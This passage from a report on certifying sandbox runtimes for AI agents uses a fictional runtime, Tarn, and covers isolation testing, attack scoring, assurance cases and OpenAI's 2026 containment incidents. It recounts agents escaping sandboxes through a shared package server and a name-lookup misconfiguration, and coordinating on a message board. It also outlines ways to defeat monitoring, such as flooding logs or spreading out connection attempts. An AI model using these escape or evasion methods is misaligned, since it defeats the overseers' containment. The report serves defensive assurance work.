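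Checking only the main thread understated Arrakis's protection, but it could also have hidden a real weakness, because a program with a system-call filter on its main thread and none on the others would have passed. The corrected check confirmed that Arrakis's other threads have filters, but not which system calls those filters permit, because the tool that lists permitted calls could not read them.

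### Unmeasured properties

Andronchik and Lokhmakov allowed five verdicts: pass, fail, partial, inconclusive and skipped. Under their rules, an inconclusive result is neither a pass nor a fail.

This mattered most for libkrun, the software that isolates microsandbox. It had no published vulnerabilities, which would have ranked it first on that axis. Andronchik and Lokhmakov left it unranked because they also found no public fuzzing of libkrun and no academic study of its security. The lack of published vulnerabilities could mean that libkrun has few flaws or that hardly anyone has looked for them.

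In 16 of 35 cases, they judged from source code that an operator could add a protection, but made clear that they had not yet checked whether the product would still work with it.

A certificate for Tarn should follow the same rule. If the assessor can't reach the name-lookup service, the report should list that route as untested next to the routes that passed.

A test that exists but never runs also leaves a property unmeasured. The Cloud Hypervisor project has 18 fuzzing programs, but its automated checks only compile them after every proposed change and don't run them. One targets the code for virtual disks. In May 2026, the project disclosed a flaw in that code that could allow a full escape. A member of the Qubes OS security team had found it in a manual audit. Andronchik and Lokhmakov thought that running the fuzzing program might have found it earlier. An assessor who asked only whether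 the project had fuzzing programs would not have learned that the automated checks don't run them.

### Patch delays

Most isolation software projects released a fix on the day they announced a flaw. The long delays came from products whose developers choose which version of this software to include. Delays for these products ranged from none to at least 471 days, and no fix was planned for Ubuntu's copy of runc.

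Arrakis had used the same version of Cloud Hypervisor since February 2025 and was 12 releases behind. Its users had gone at least 90 days without a fix for a critical information leak and at least a week without the fix for the virtual-disk flaw. The default version of Firecracker in self-hosted E2B had lacked a fix for one of the two boundary flaws for at least 44 days. E2B does not publish which version of Firecracker its hosted service runs, so Andronchik and Lokhmakov recorded that delay as unknown.

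gVisor's users were in the opposite position. For four flaws, Google had released the fix between 165 and 458 days before the flaw received a public identifier. People who kept gVisor up to date were protected before most attackers could have read about the problem.

An assessor should therefore read every component's version from the running system and check it against the latest list of known flaws. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) requires laboratories to repeat their vulnerability database search if 30 days or more pass before the final report. Under that rule, a laboratory that searched on 1 May 2026 and reported on 24 May could have missed the Cloud Hypervisor flaw, which became public on 14 May. For a runtime that has to contain capable agents, requiring a search on the day of the report is a better rule and takes little effort.

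### Threats outside the comparison

Andronchik is affiliated with fellows.tech and orbitalab.dev, and Lokhmakov with fellows.tech. They published their test code, so the makers of the five products can repeat the measurements. The results are for versions from May 2026, and the makers may have updated their products since.

The study assumes that one organisation runs untrusted code on its own machines. It excludes attacks by one customer on another, leaks through processor timing and caches, attacks on the systems that manage the sandboxes, and live attempts to exploit unpublished flaws. Andronchik and Lokhmakov left network egress controls for a second part.

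These exclusions matter for a hosted product like Tarn, which runs many customers' agents and manages them centrally. A buyer can use the study to choose an isolation layer, but would need other tests for the network, including routes like the one OpenAI's agents took.

### Adversarial testing from inside the sandbox

Specialists should start with full control of a sandbox, as if the agent had already turned hostile. If they first have to persuade a well-behaved model to attack, they may end up testing the model instead of the sandbox. In Fokou's preliminary runs, three models refused every harmful request, so the attacks failed whether or not his protections were on. A smaller model complied readily.

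He then bypassed the model and sent 280 harmful actions directly to the part of OpenParallax that approves or blocks them. The default settings blocked 277 of these and none of 50 legitimate actions. The strictest settings blocked all 280, but also 18 of the 50 legitimate ones. His first version had done worse, and he added rules to close the gaps that testing revealed. The final figures therefore partly measure how well he fixed known problems, and new attacks might succeed more often. They also cover only the approval step, not the sandbox underneath.

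Laboratories already have a good list of things to try in CCMB's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), the handbook for Common Criteria evaluations. It advises evaluators to consider using a component for an unexpected purpose and exploiting shared writable files, both of which OpenAI's agents did with the package server.

AI agents should be among the testers, since agents are the attackers the runtime has to contain. Their developer would have to switch off the safety filters that make them refuse such work. With the filters off, an agent that escapes the runtime could cause a real incident, so the test needs its own outer boundary, such as a copy of Tarn on machines with no connection to any other network, and staff who can stop it at once.

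It also helps to plant a flaw and see whether the testers find it. Andronchik and Lokhmakov mention SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark in which agents try to escape from containers with planted weaknesses. If a team misses a planted flaw of moderate difficulty, its failure to find other flaws is weak evidence that none exist.

### Rating the attacker

The assessor also has to decide how strong an attacker the runtime must withstand. The Common Criteria rates an attack by adding up points for five factors. More points mean that the attack is harder and that only a stronger attacker could carry it out. These are the points in the 2017 edition of the handbook:

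| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find the flaw, prepare the attack and carry it out | Up to a day 0; a week 1; two weeks 2; one month 4; two months 7; three months 10; rising to 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; known to very few people 11 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
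| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; custom-built 7; several custom-built types 9 |

An attack that scores 0 to 9 requires an attacker with only basic attack potential. A score of 10 to 13 requires enhanced-basic potential, 14 to 19 moderate, and 20 to 24 high. Attacks that score 25 or more are beyond the scale. A product passes if every attack that works against it needs a stronger attacker than the evaluation assumes.

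Suppose there is an unknown flaw in a service that Tarn's sandboxes can reach. The following scores are illustrative and do not come from any real evaluation:

| Factor | Human expert, three months | Same expertise, one week | Less expertise, one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Expertise | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Access | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 11 | 8 |
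| Attacker needed | High | Enhanced-basic | Basic |

All three columns describe the same flaw in the same product. With a score of 20, Tarn could pass the vulnerability analysis at EAL5, which assumes a moderate attacker. If an AI agent cuts the time to a week, the score falls to 11 and Tarn fails at EAL4. If the agent also lets a less skilled person carry out the attack, Tarn cannot withstand even the weakest attacker on the scale.

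A laboratory could object to the last column by arguing that the attack still takes an expert, and the agent is that expert. The score would then stay at 11, which still fails at EAL4. Three months would be harder to defend, because OpenAI's agents reached the internet within two weeks of posting their first message, although some of the work may have started earlier. Agents' abilities are also changing quickly. In UK AI Security Institute measurements cited by Andronchik and Lokhmakov, the average number of steps agents completed in simulated cyberattacks rose from 1.7 to 9.8 in about 18 months. Those results date from March 2026, and developers have released stronger models since.

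None of the five factors measures how many attackers work at once. A thousand agents can search a thousand parts of a service in the time one expert needs to search a few. An assessor could account for this by estimating the time the whole group needs, but should state that choice in the report.

The rating also affects which attacks evaluators try. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security notes that evaluators need not test possible weaknesses that seem to require a stronger attacker than the evaluation assumes. If the estimate of how long an attack takes is outdated, evaluators may therefore leave that attack out of the test plan. A laboratory scoring a real attack under the 2022 edition should check CCMB's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025), since some of its corrections are mandatory.

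### Checking that the monitoring noticed

The assessor now has a timed list of everything the testers did, and can match it against the alerts the company provides for the same period. For each serious attempt, the report should state whether an alert appeared, how long it took, who read it and what that person decided, because the OpenAI incident showed that an alert alone isn't enough.

The people who answer alerts should not know when the test will happen, or they will pay unusual attention. One manager should know, so that someone can tell the test apart from a real attack that happens at the same time.

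A capable attacker may go after the monitoring first. CCMB advises evaluators to test what happens when they fill the audit log, flood the alarm queue or stop the program that writes the log. They should also try to delay alerts until they are useless. For Tarn, the assessor could stop one machine from sending its logs and see how long the company takes to notice. The assessor could also spread forbidden connection attempts over several days, since many alarms react only to a burst.

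The report should give the results for prevention and monitoring separately, because good monitoring doesn't show that an attack was prevented. If code in a sandbox can send out an access token in one second, an alert ten minutes later may limit the damage, but it comes too late to prevent the leak.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the testers make 300 attempts to break out of Tarn and none succeeds. Assume for now that the attempts are independent and that each has the same unknown probability *p* of success. The probability that all 300 fail is then (1 − *p*)^300. The largest value of *p* that would still produce such a clean record 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

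(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

A quick approximation is to divide three by the number of trials, which gives 1% for 300 clean trials. If Tarn runs 10,000 agents a day and each makes a similar attempt, a 1% rate means about 100 escapes a day. The true number may well be zero, but 300 clean trials aren't enough to rule out 100 a day.

| Independent trials without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures this allows in 10,000 runs |
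|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | About 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | About 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 1 |

Testers can also easily get a clean record by luck. If one escape attempt in 1,000 succeeded, Tarn would have about ten escapes a day, but the testers would still have a 74% chance of seeing none in 300 attempts.

The same formula applies to legitimate actions. Fokou's default settings blocked none of the 50 tested, but even if those 50 were a random sample of normal work, the true rate of wrongly blocked actions could be as high as 6%.

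An imperfect detector raises the upper bound on the violation rate. If it catches only five out of eight violations, as Singh and Srinivasa's did with encoded secrets, 300 trials with no detections give a bound of about 1.6% instead of 1%.

The assumption of independence is often wrong. Suppose the 300 attempts consist of 30 different attacks, each repeated ten times. If each attack always works or always fails, the repeats add nothing, so the test has only 30 trials and the bound is 9.5%. Attempts by copies of one model can also overlap, because the copies tend to try similar attacks. Attempts can also depend on shared conditions. For example, if all 300 sandboxes ran on one machine, the test would miss a bad setting on another machine.

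Adaptive attackers are a more basic problem, because they study each refusal and change their approach instead of choosing attempts at random. They can also share what they learn, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board. Almost every attempt may fail until one agent finds a route and tells the others, after which almost every attempt may succeed. A bound on *p* from before the discovery therefore does not apply afterward. A new model can also invalidate the bound, even if the runtime has not changed.

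The bound is still useful for faults that occur roughly at random. An assessor could pick 300 sandboxes from Tarn's production system over several weeks, on different machines, and check whether each started with its network rules in place. If all did, the assessor could fairly report that at most about 1% of sandboxes start without their rules. No one knows enough to give a percentage for attacks by a capable agent, so the assessor should instead report what the attackers were, how long they worked, what access and information they had, which routes they tried, and whether they found the planted flaw.

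## Arguing from the evidence to the certified claim

After testing the fictional runtime Tarn, the assessor has a trace table, several hundred probe results, a report from the specialists who attacked the sandbox, and a timed list of alerts. The company wants to publish a one-sentence claim that covers every sandbox and every route out. Each result covers only one behaviour under one set of conditions, so the results alone do not establish that claim.

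Bayes' rule shows how little a large number of passes can mean. A passed test multiplies the odds that a claim is true by

P(pass if the claim is true) / P(pass if the claim is false).

Suppose the assessor makes 300 direct connection attempts and the firewall drops them all. The firewall would also drop them all if Tarn leaked data only through its package service. Both probabilities are then 1, so their ratio is 1 and the 300 passes are no evidence about that leak. A single request for a made-up package would provide more evidence, because its result depends on whether the service relays data.

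Someone has to explain which results bear on which part of the claim, and why together they are enough. Engineers usually write this explanation as an assurance case. In *Software Evidence in the Aviation Domain*, Holloway (2015) warned a meeting on software certification of the "grave dangers" of emphasising evidence over argument.

### The parts of an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. Engineers call it a safety case when the property is safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the argument as defensible and made for a particular use of the system, and traces the method to safety-critical industries.

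Holloway and Graydon list five components of a well-structured case:

- A claim is a statement about the system that can be true or false, such as "the package service never relays data".
- Evidence is the body of known facts that the case relies on, such as test results, settings and proofs.
- The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Holloway and Graydon call the reason that connects them a "warrant", a term from the study of argumentation.
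- Context fixes the meaning of the words and the conditions under which the claim applies, such as the release and the network setting.
- An assumption is a statement that the case needs but does not argue for, such as that the processor keeps virtual machines apart.

A common definition of a safety case, from a British military standard, also requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Holloway and Graydon left these words out of their definition because a document can be a safety case and still be a bad one.

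Large cases are hard to follow as prose, so engineers often draw them. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the top claim is a rectangle. Lines lead down from it to a parallelogram, which gives the strategy for dividing the claim, and from there to rectangles with narrower claims. The division continues until each claim is supported by a piece of evidence, drawn as a circle. Boxes at the side hold the context, assumptions and justifications, and a small diamond marks a claim that nobody has argued for yet.

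The layout has a logical meaning. In Holloway and Graydon's version, if several lines lead down from a claim, the claim needs everything they lead to. Lower claims also inherit the context and assumptions of the claims above them, so if Tarn's top claim applies only to the "isolated" network setting, a test run under the "standard" setting cannot support any claim beneath it.

The other common form, claims-arguments-evidence (CAE), comes from the London consultancy Adelard and has three main symbols, one for each word in its name. Authors using CAE have to put an argument between a claim and whatever supports it, which makes a missing reason easier to spot. The quality of the reasons matters much more than the notation.

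### The argument that DO-178C leaves unstated

A developer complies with the aviation standard DO-178C by meeting its prescribed objectives, and the standard does not require an assurance case. According to *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases*, a NASA report, the general difference between the two approaches is that standards essentially specify only the evidence to produce, while an assurance case adds an explicit argument.

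DO-178C still depends on the argument that software meeting its objectives is acceptably safe. In work for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon wrote this argument out in a style close to GSN. They kept to the standard's own words, speculated as little as possible, and finished reconstructing the argument before evaluating it.

At level D, the lowest level with any objectives, the top claim is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. Two main claims support it, that the software's high-level requirements are a satisfactory refinement of the requirements for the whole system and that the finished program satisfies those high-level requirements. Both are necessary because a program can satisfy badly derived requirements.

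The first of these rests on three objectives. The high-level requirements must comply with the system requirements, be accurate and consistent, and trace back to the system requirements. Holloway and Graydon searched DO-178C and its supporting documents for the reason these three are sufficient and found none, so they could write only that meeting them is sufficient for level D. The standard also leaves "accurate" undefined, so they had to add an assumption that it is defined elsewhere.

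This standard has a long record in aviation, and it may well work for reasons its writers never stated. Agent runtimes have no such record, and if someone wrote a checklist for them today without giving reasons, nobody could tell which items would still be enough against a new kind of agent.

Holloway and Graydon also separated the main argument, which is about the software, from a "confidence argument" about whether to believe the evidence. This separation helps keep readers from mistaking good record-keeping for good isolation. For Tarn, the claim that the firewall refused the connection belongs to the main argument, while the claim that the assessor would have noticed a successful connection belongs to the confidence argument.

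### A case for Tarn's egress claim

Suppose the company repairs the name-lookup service and the template for new projects, and releases the repaired version as Tarn 3.4.2. The assessor repeats the affected tests. The top claim is still the Security Target's claim that code in a sandbox with the "isolated" setting cannot exchange data with an outside computer by any route, except for the results that the harness passes on. The context includes the new release and the attacker described in the Security Target.

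The argument breaks this claim into four conditions, each ruling out one way it could fail. Data can leave the sandbox only by some route, so the claim is true if the assessor knows every route, every route is blocked, code in the sandbox cannot disable the blocks, and customers' sandboxes match the ones tested.

Each of these four subclaims needs evidence, and the assessor then looks for defeaters. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a step in the case. It may suggest that a claim is false, that a piece of evidence is unreliable, or that the claim does not follow even if the evidence is sound. Each defeater must be answered in the case or recorded there as remaining doubt. The findings below are invented.

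| Subclaim | Evidence | Defeater | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The assessor's list includes every route out of a sandbox | A tool's analysis of the live network settings; a second list compiled from the machines themselves | The company had missed the name-lookup route, so there may be other gaps | Answered: the two lists agree, and different people compiled them |
| 2. Every route refuses to carry data to or from an outside computer | Rules traced to the Security Target; probes with random markers, watched at the receiving end | The probes may have failed only because the network was down | Answered: an approved package arrived during every round |
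| 3. Sandboxed code cannot take control of any part of Tarn that it can reach | Three weeks of attacks from inside sandboxes; no published flaws in the versions running | The package service is shared by all sandboxes and has its own internet connection, so one unknown flaw could open a way out | Open: the testers did not get in, but they also missed one of two planted flaws |
| 4. Customers' sandboxes have the tested configuration | 300 sandboxes sampled from projects set to "isolated", all with their network rules in place | Projects created before version 3.4.2 may still use "standard" | Upheld: the verdict has to exclude them |

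The third defeater describes the weakness behind OpenAI's July incident. A reviewer can raise it without knowing of a flaw in the package service, because any network diagram would show that every sandbox can reach the service and that the service can reach the internet. An assurance case for OpenAI's research runtime could have included the same defeater in April 2026, months before anyone knew which flaws the agents would use. Its writers might have missed it, though, because OpenAI regarded the server as part of the protection.

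More testing would not fully answer this defeater. The Security Target assumes an attacker who can find unknown flaws, and three weeks without a break-in can't show that there are none. The missed planted flaw makes the clean result weaker still. So the assessor can honestly certify only something like this:

> In Tarn 3.4.2, code in a sandbox set to "isolated", with no tools or destinations added, can reach an outside computer only through the results that the harness passes on, unless it takes control of the package service or another part of Tarn. Testers with full control of a sandbox tried for three weeks to take control of such a part and failed. They missed one of two flaws planted to check their work. Older projects may use a different setting.

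The verdict is longer and less marketable than the original claim, "agents have no internet access". A buyer who fears only careless agents may find the verdict sufficient, but a buyer who runs very capable agents without safety filters can see that the certificate leaves out the attack that matters most.

The company could get a broader verdict by dividing the package service into two machines. The first would download packages for staff to approve, and the second would hold approved copies for the sandboxes and have no connection to the internet. Packages would move only from the first to the second. An agent that took over the second machine would still have no way out through it. The answer to the defeater would then not depend on how long the testers tried, though the assessor would have to check the transfer between the machines as a new route.

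### The weakest-link rule

The evidence for the four subclaims varies widely in quality, and the assessor has to decide how much the verdict can rest on them. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes a rule for this. The paper uses "sandbox" for any controlled test environment, including driving simulators and industrial test sites, and examines what a result from one can show about the world outside.

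Singh and colleagues grade the evidence as absent, weak, moderate or strong on fifteen dimensions, such as containment, network realism and whether someone else could repeat the experiment. A "strong" grade requires documented measurements and records that others can review. "Moderate" means the capability is documented and plausible, but the validation is incomplete. If the public evidence is too limited to judge, the dimension is graded "unclear", which counts as absent.

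The reviewer then picks the dimensions that the claim needs, meaning those whose failure would sink the argument by itself. The claim can have no higher grade than the lowest of these:

grade of claim *D* = minimum of the grades of all dimensions necessary for *D*.

One of their four examples concerns software agents tested with imitation websites and tools. Suppose an agent completes most of its tasks there, and its developer concludes that it is safe to use with real accounts. The logs are complete and anyone can repeat the runs, so the evidence is strong on two dimensions. But there is no evidence that the permission limits would contain the agent in a real account, so the developer's claim is unsupported. The tests support the narrower claim that the agent completes most of its tasks with the tools it had in the test.

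The rule might apply to Tarn's subclaims as follows. The evidence for the list of routes and for the refusals is strong. The evidence on customers' configurations is moderate, because about 1% of sandboxes could still lack their rules even after 300 clean samples. The evidence against a takeover is weak, so the full claim from the Security Target is also rated "weak", and another thousand connection probes would not raise that rating.

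The narrower verdict is graded "moderate" because it doesn't cover takeovers and so no longer needs subclaim 3. Leaving out subclaim 3 is legitimate only because the verdict states the condition openly. Singh and colleagues insist that a reviewer may not remove a dimension just because its grade is inconvenient. If the company drops the "provided that" condition from its advertisement, the advertised claim needs subclaim 3 again and its grade returns to "weak".

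### Multiplying confidences

A more familiar approach gives each subclaim a probability and multiplies them. Suppose the assessor is 95% confident of subclaims 1 and 2, 60% confident of subclaim 3 and 90% confident of subclaim 4. The product is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.90 ≈ 0.49.

This is the probability that all four are true if they are independent, meaning that learning one is false would not change the assessor's confidence in the others. Independence is doubtful for Tarn, because a mistake in the network diagram could cause errors in both the list of routes and the choice of probes.

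Whatever the dependence between the subclaims, the chance that all four are true lies between 40% and 60%. It cannot exceed 60%, the lowest single figure, and it reaches 60% only if the other subclaims never fail unless subclaim 3 fails too. It drops to 40% if no two subclaims ever fail together, because the doubts of 5, 5, 40 and 10 points then add up to 60.

| Way of combining | Tarn's four subclaims | Twenty subclaims at 95% each | Assumption about dependence |
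|---|---|---|---|
| Take the lowest | 60% | 95% | The doubts overlap completely |
| Multiply | 49% | 36% | The subclaims are independent |
| Subtract the sum of the doubts | 40% | 0% | None; this is the worst case |

The column for twenty subclaims shows that twenty small doubts can amount to a large one while the minimum used by the weakest-link rule stays at 95%. Singh and colleagues do not present their grade as a probability or a lower limit on reliability, and they warn that strong grades on every dimension do not prove that the dimensions are jointly sufficient. Their rule only prevents a strong result from offsetting a weak one, so the assessor still has to consider how many moderate doubts the case contains.

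The independence assumption can also make a case look too strong. Suppose two tests check for the same leak, and each would miss it 20% of the time. If they are independent, both miss it only 4% of the time. If both rely on the same faulty list of addresses, they miss it together, nearly 20% of the time. Multiplying the probabilities is therefore too pessimistic when a claim needs several related subclaims to be true, and too optimistic when several related tests support the same subclaim.

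The figures are judgements, and the arithmetic can make them seem more exact than they are. Rushby (2017) reports that Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined 12 proposed methods for calculating confidence in assurance cases. When they slightly altered the inventors' own examples, they found that every method could produce implausible results. In Rushby's view, the methods treated a case as a collection of evidence and ignored the logic connecting it. For a runtime certificate, grades with written reasons are probably better, and the assessor can keep percentages for quantities measured by sampling, such as the share of sandboxes that start with their rules in place.

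### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known failure of an assurance case involves the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft, for which the manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared a safety case between 2001 and 2005. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaked or overflowing fuel had most probably reached a hot air duct. This risk had been in the design for decades, and the safety case was meant to find such risks.

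Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The people involved had assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to support that assumption. When BAE Systems met its customer to present the work as finished, about 40% of the hazards were still open and another 30% were unclassified. According to the Review, the company did not disclose these figures at the meeting. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without properly checking it.

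Three general criticisms of assurance cases apply to the Nimrod. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long argued that such cases invite confirmation bias. Someone whose task is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence of safety and interpret doubtful results favorably. She would rather have engineers look for ways the system could cause harm.

The second criticism is that authors often write the argument after the decision. A company that has already announced a launch date will not welcome a case that concludes the product is not ready. Like the Nimrod team, Tarn's company might argue from its past record, since thousands of customers have used the product for two years without an escape. But that record would look the same if an escape route existed and no agent had used it yet.

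Third, assessors can end up reviewing the writing instead of the evidence. A well-written case is easy to read and comment on, while checking whether a cited test ran on the current release takes a day. An assessor can spend weeks improving the wording of a case whose evidence describes a configuration no customer uses.

Careful authors also make logical mistakes. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight, Holloway and Pease, 2006) examines three real safety arguments, two about European air traffic and one about a proposed nuclear waste store in Switzerland, and finds fallacies in all three. Its categories include leaving out key evidence, drawing a conclusion that the evidence does not support, and generalising from too few examples. The fallacies do not mean that the systems were unsafe, and three arguments are too few to estimate how common such mistakes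 are. But these were important public documents, and their reviewers had not removed the errors.

"Every direct connection failed, so the sandbox has no internet access" would belong in the second category.

### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", making them short and easy to understand, and having people who know the system write them. Defenders of assurance cases similarly reply that most of the criticisms describe badly made cases. This reply is partly fair, because a Nimrod checklist filled in by people who already thought the aircraft was safe would hardly have been better, and the written case at least left a record in which the inquiry could find the gaps.

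The reply is more convincing when the method itself changes, as in Assurance 2.0, developed by Robin Bloomfield of Adelard and John Rushby of the research institute SRI. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue that no single number can express confidence in a case. They ask developers to search for defeaters, or reasons to doubt the case, while they are building it, and to record each one with its resolution so that reviewers can follow the process.

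Their standard for a finished case is demanding. Confidence should be "indefeasible", meaning that the authors have looked so thoroughly that they can't think of any credible new information that would change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, approach this goal from four directions:

- Logical soundness: if the evidence and assumptions are accepted, does the top claim really follow? Tarn's case would fail here if it lacked the subclaim about the completeness of the list.
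- Probabilistic assessment: how strongly does each piece of evidence favour the claim over its opposite? The 300 direct connections would score nothing on the question of the package service.
- Dialectical examination: have people tried to defeat the case, and how did the authors respond?
- Residual risks: which doubts remain, and has someone consciously accepted them?

Under this approach, a named person would have to accept the open defeater about Tarn's package service, or the claim would have to be narrower.

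Defeaters reduce confirmation bias only if someone wants to find them. An author can fill a case with easy objections and answer them all, so the company should not be the only source of defeaters. For Tarn, the assessor could ask the specialists who attacked the runtime to write defeaters before seeing the company's answers, and could pay them for each one that leads to a change in the claim.

The method does less to address the third criticism, because a case full of defeaters gives assessors even more prose to review. Assessors can counter this by picking one piece of evidence at random for every subclaim and trying to reproduce it on the running system. If the case cites a firewall rule, for example, they read the rule on a production machine. If they find a mismatch, they have reason to check all the other evidence.

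### Evidence that assurance cases improve decisions

Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people, and other industries have adopted them. In a report for NASA, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) describe twelve example uses from a range of fields. Such examples show that organisations find assurance cases practical, but they are poor evidence that the cases improve safety, because an industry that introduces safety cases after a disaster usually changes its equipment, training and inspections as well.

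Researchers who favour the method admit the problem. Ibrahim Habli, who also co-wrote *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Safety Cases* (2020). They wanted researchers to establish what needs safety cases are supposed to meet, explain how the practice would meet them, and measure whether it does and at what cost. They were still asking which research methods could produce that evidence. *Towards Efficacy Hypotheses for Safety Cases* (Graydon, 2020) addresses an earlier step, how to state the supposed benefits as hypotheses.

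Agent runtimes would suit an experiment on whether assurance cases help assessors find gaps. Researchers could take the test results for one runtime, plant a gap such as an unlisted route, and give the results to fifty assessors, half of whom would also get an assurance case. The share of each group that found the gap would show whether the case helped them or only reassured them. Until someone does this, the argument for assurance cases rests mostly on the reasoning that they let assessors identify the step that fails, which a folder of test results does not.

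### OpenAI's safety cases

The idea has been popular in AI safety for some years. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and presented safety cases as one way to do so. OpenAI adopted the idea for its training runs after the July incident.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.) Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It doubted that safety cases for AI models could soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new and complex behaviour emerges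 at each level of ability.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), the guidelines also call for several senior managers to review each safety case, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist. Any of them should be able to veto the run, and the managers in charge of it should answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. This is a sensible defence against arguments written after the decision, though everyone with a veto works for OpenAI.

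Another guideline is that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. That rule would not have stopped the ExploitGym run in June, because the on-call staff responded to the alert and let the run continue.

OpenAI had introduced safety cases by 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, and required a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research because it does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. Frontier training runs without an internet connection, behind three barriers: the sandbox, a virtual machine, and a network and cloud boundary around the whole cluster.

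In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that OpenAI had removed potentially vulnerable shared services, tightened network restrictions and kept a significant number of workloads paused until it could upgrade their environments.

The new boundary has had its own defeaters. On 20 September, in the incident that Green mentioned, an agent used a misconfiguration in the name-lookup system to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks at two independent layers.

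OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models attack the boundary. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on 23 October, groups their findings under escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks, the three things the isolation is meant to prevent. OpenAI deserves credit for looking for these failures and publishing the result, and the findings are much better evidence of a serious search than a clean record would be.

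A central system called Control Room can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. Frontier research jobs also halt if Control Room itself fails. In September, nearly all the delay came before the order, while people decided what to do. OpenAI has since made jobs stop automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, which would remove most of that delay in the cases that monitoring recognises.

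Outsiders can check little of this. They can compare OpenAI's documents with each other and with its incident reports, as above, but they cannot send a probe from a research sandbox or measure how long a stop order takes. The published documents describe controls and good practice without giving a complete case for a particular training run. Outsiders test the most capable models at public release, but isolation matters most during research. The four embedded assessors could narrow this gap if OpenAI assigned them to check the boundary as well.

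OpenAI could let outsiders judge the argument without giving them access to the machines. For one training run, it could publish the exact isolation claim, the routes it considered, the assumptions, and every defeater its own models found, each marked as fixed, accepted or still open. It could withhold technical details of the open ones. An embedded assessor with access to the cluster could then retest several entries marked "fixed".

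## Keeping the certificate tied to the running software

The assessor's verdict applies to Tarn 3.4.2, but the company releases a new version every week. Within days, customers' agents are running on software that nobody outside the company has examined. Because Tarn is hosted, its customers cannot check for themselves which version is running. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes this as a general problem with cloud services. Even if a service were entirely open source, users' devices had no widely deployed way to confirm that it was running an unmodified version.

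Drift is change in a product, its configuration or its dependencies after an assessment. It can make an accurate certificate misleading even if nobody lied.

### Fifty-two releases behind

Suppose a laboratory starts a 12-month evaluation of the current release. The company ships 52 more releases while the laboratory works, so the certificate is 52 releases out of date when it appears and 104 out of date a year later. Most of those releases have nothing to do with isolation. But if each has an independent 2% chance of breaking the certified claim, the chance that none of the 52 did so is

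0.98^52 ≈ 35%.

| Chance that a release breaks the claim | Claim intact after 6 releases | After 52 | After 104 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 59% | 35% |
| 2% | 89% | 35% | 12% |
| 5% | 74% | 7% | 0.5% |

The percentages in the first column are invented. A six-week assessment gives customers a much better chance of running the assessed release than a 12-month one, but even a one-week assessment would finish one release behind the current one. Customers therefore need a way to tell which release is running, and the company and its assessor need rules on which changes require new tests.

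### From reviewed source code to a running machine

Four techniques together can show customers which release is running. All of them use fingerprints (cryptographic hashes), short values that a program computes from a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint.

Tying the certificate to the running software starts with a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file. This matters because an assessor reads source code, but machines run the binary files that a compiler makes from it. Two builds of the same source often differ because the tools insert details such as the time and folder names, but engineers can remove these differences. The assessor then compiles the reviewed source and checks that the result has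 the same fingerprint as the company's release. This would reveal a release built from other code, though a compromised compiler could still put the same hidden flaw into both copies.

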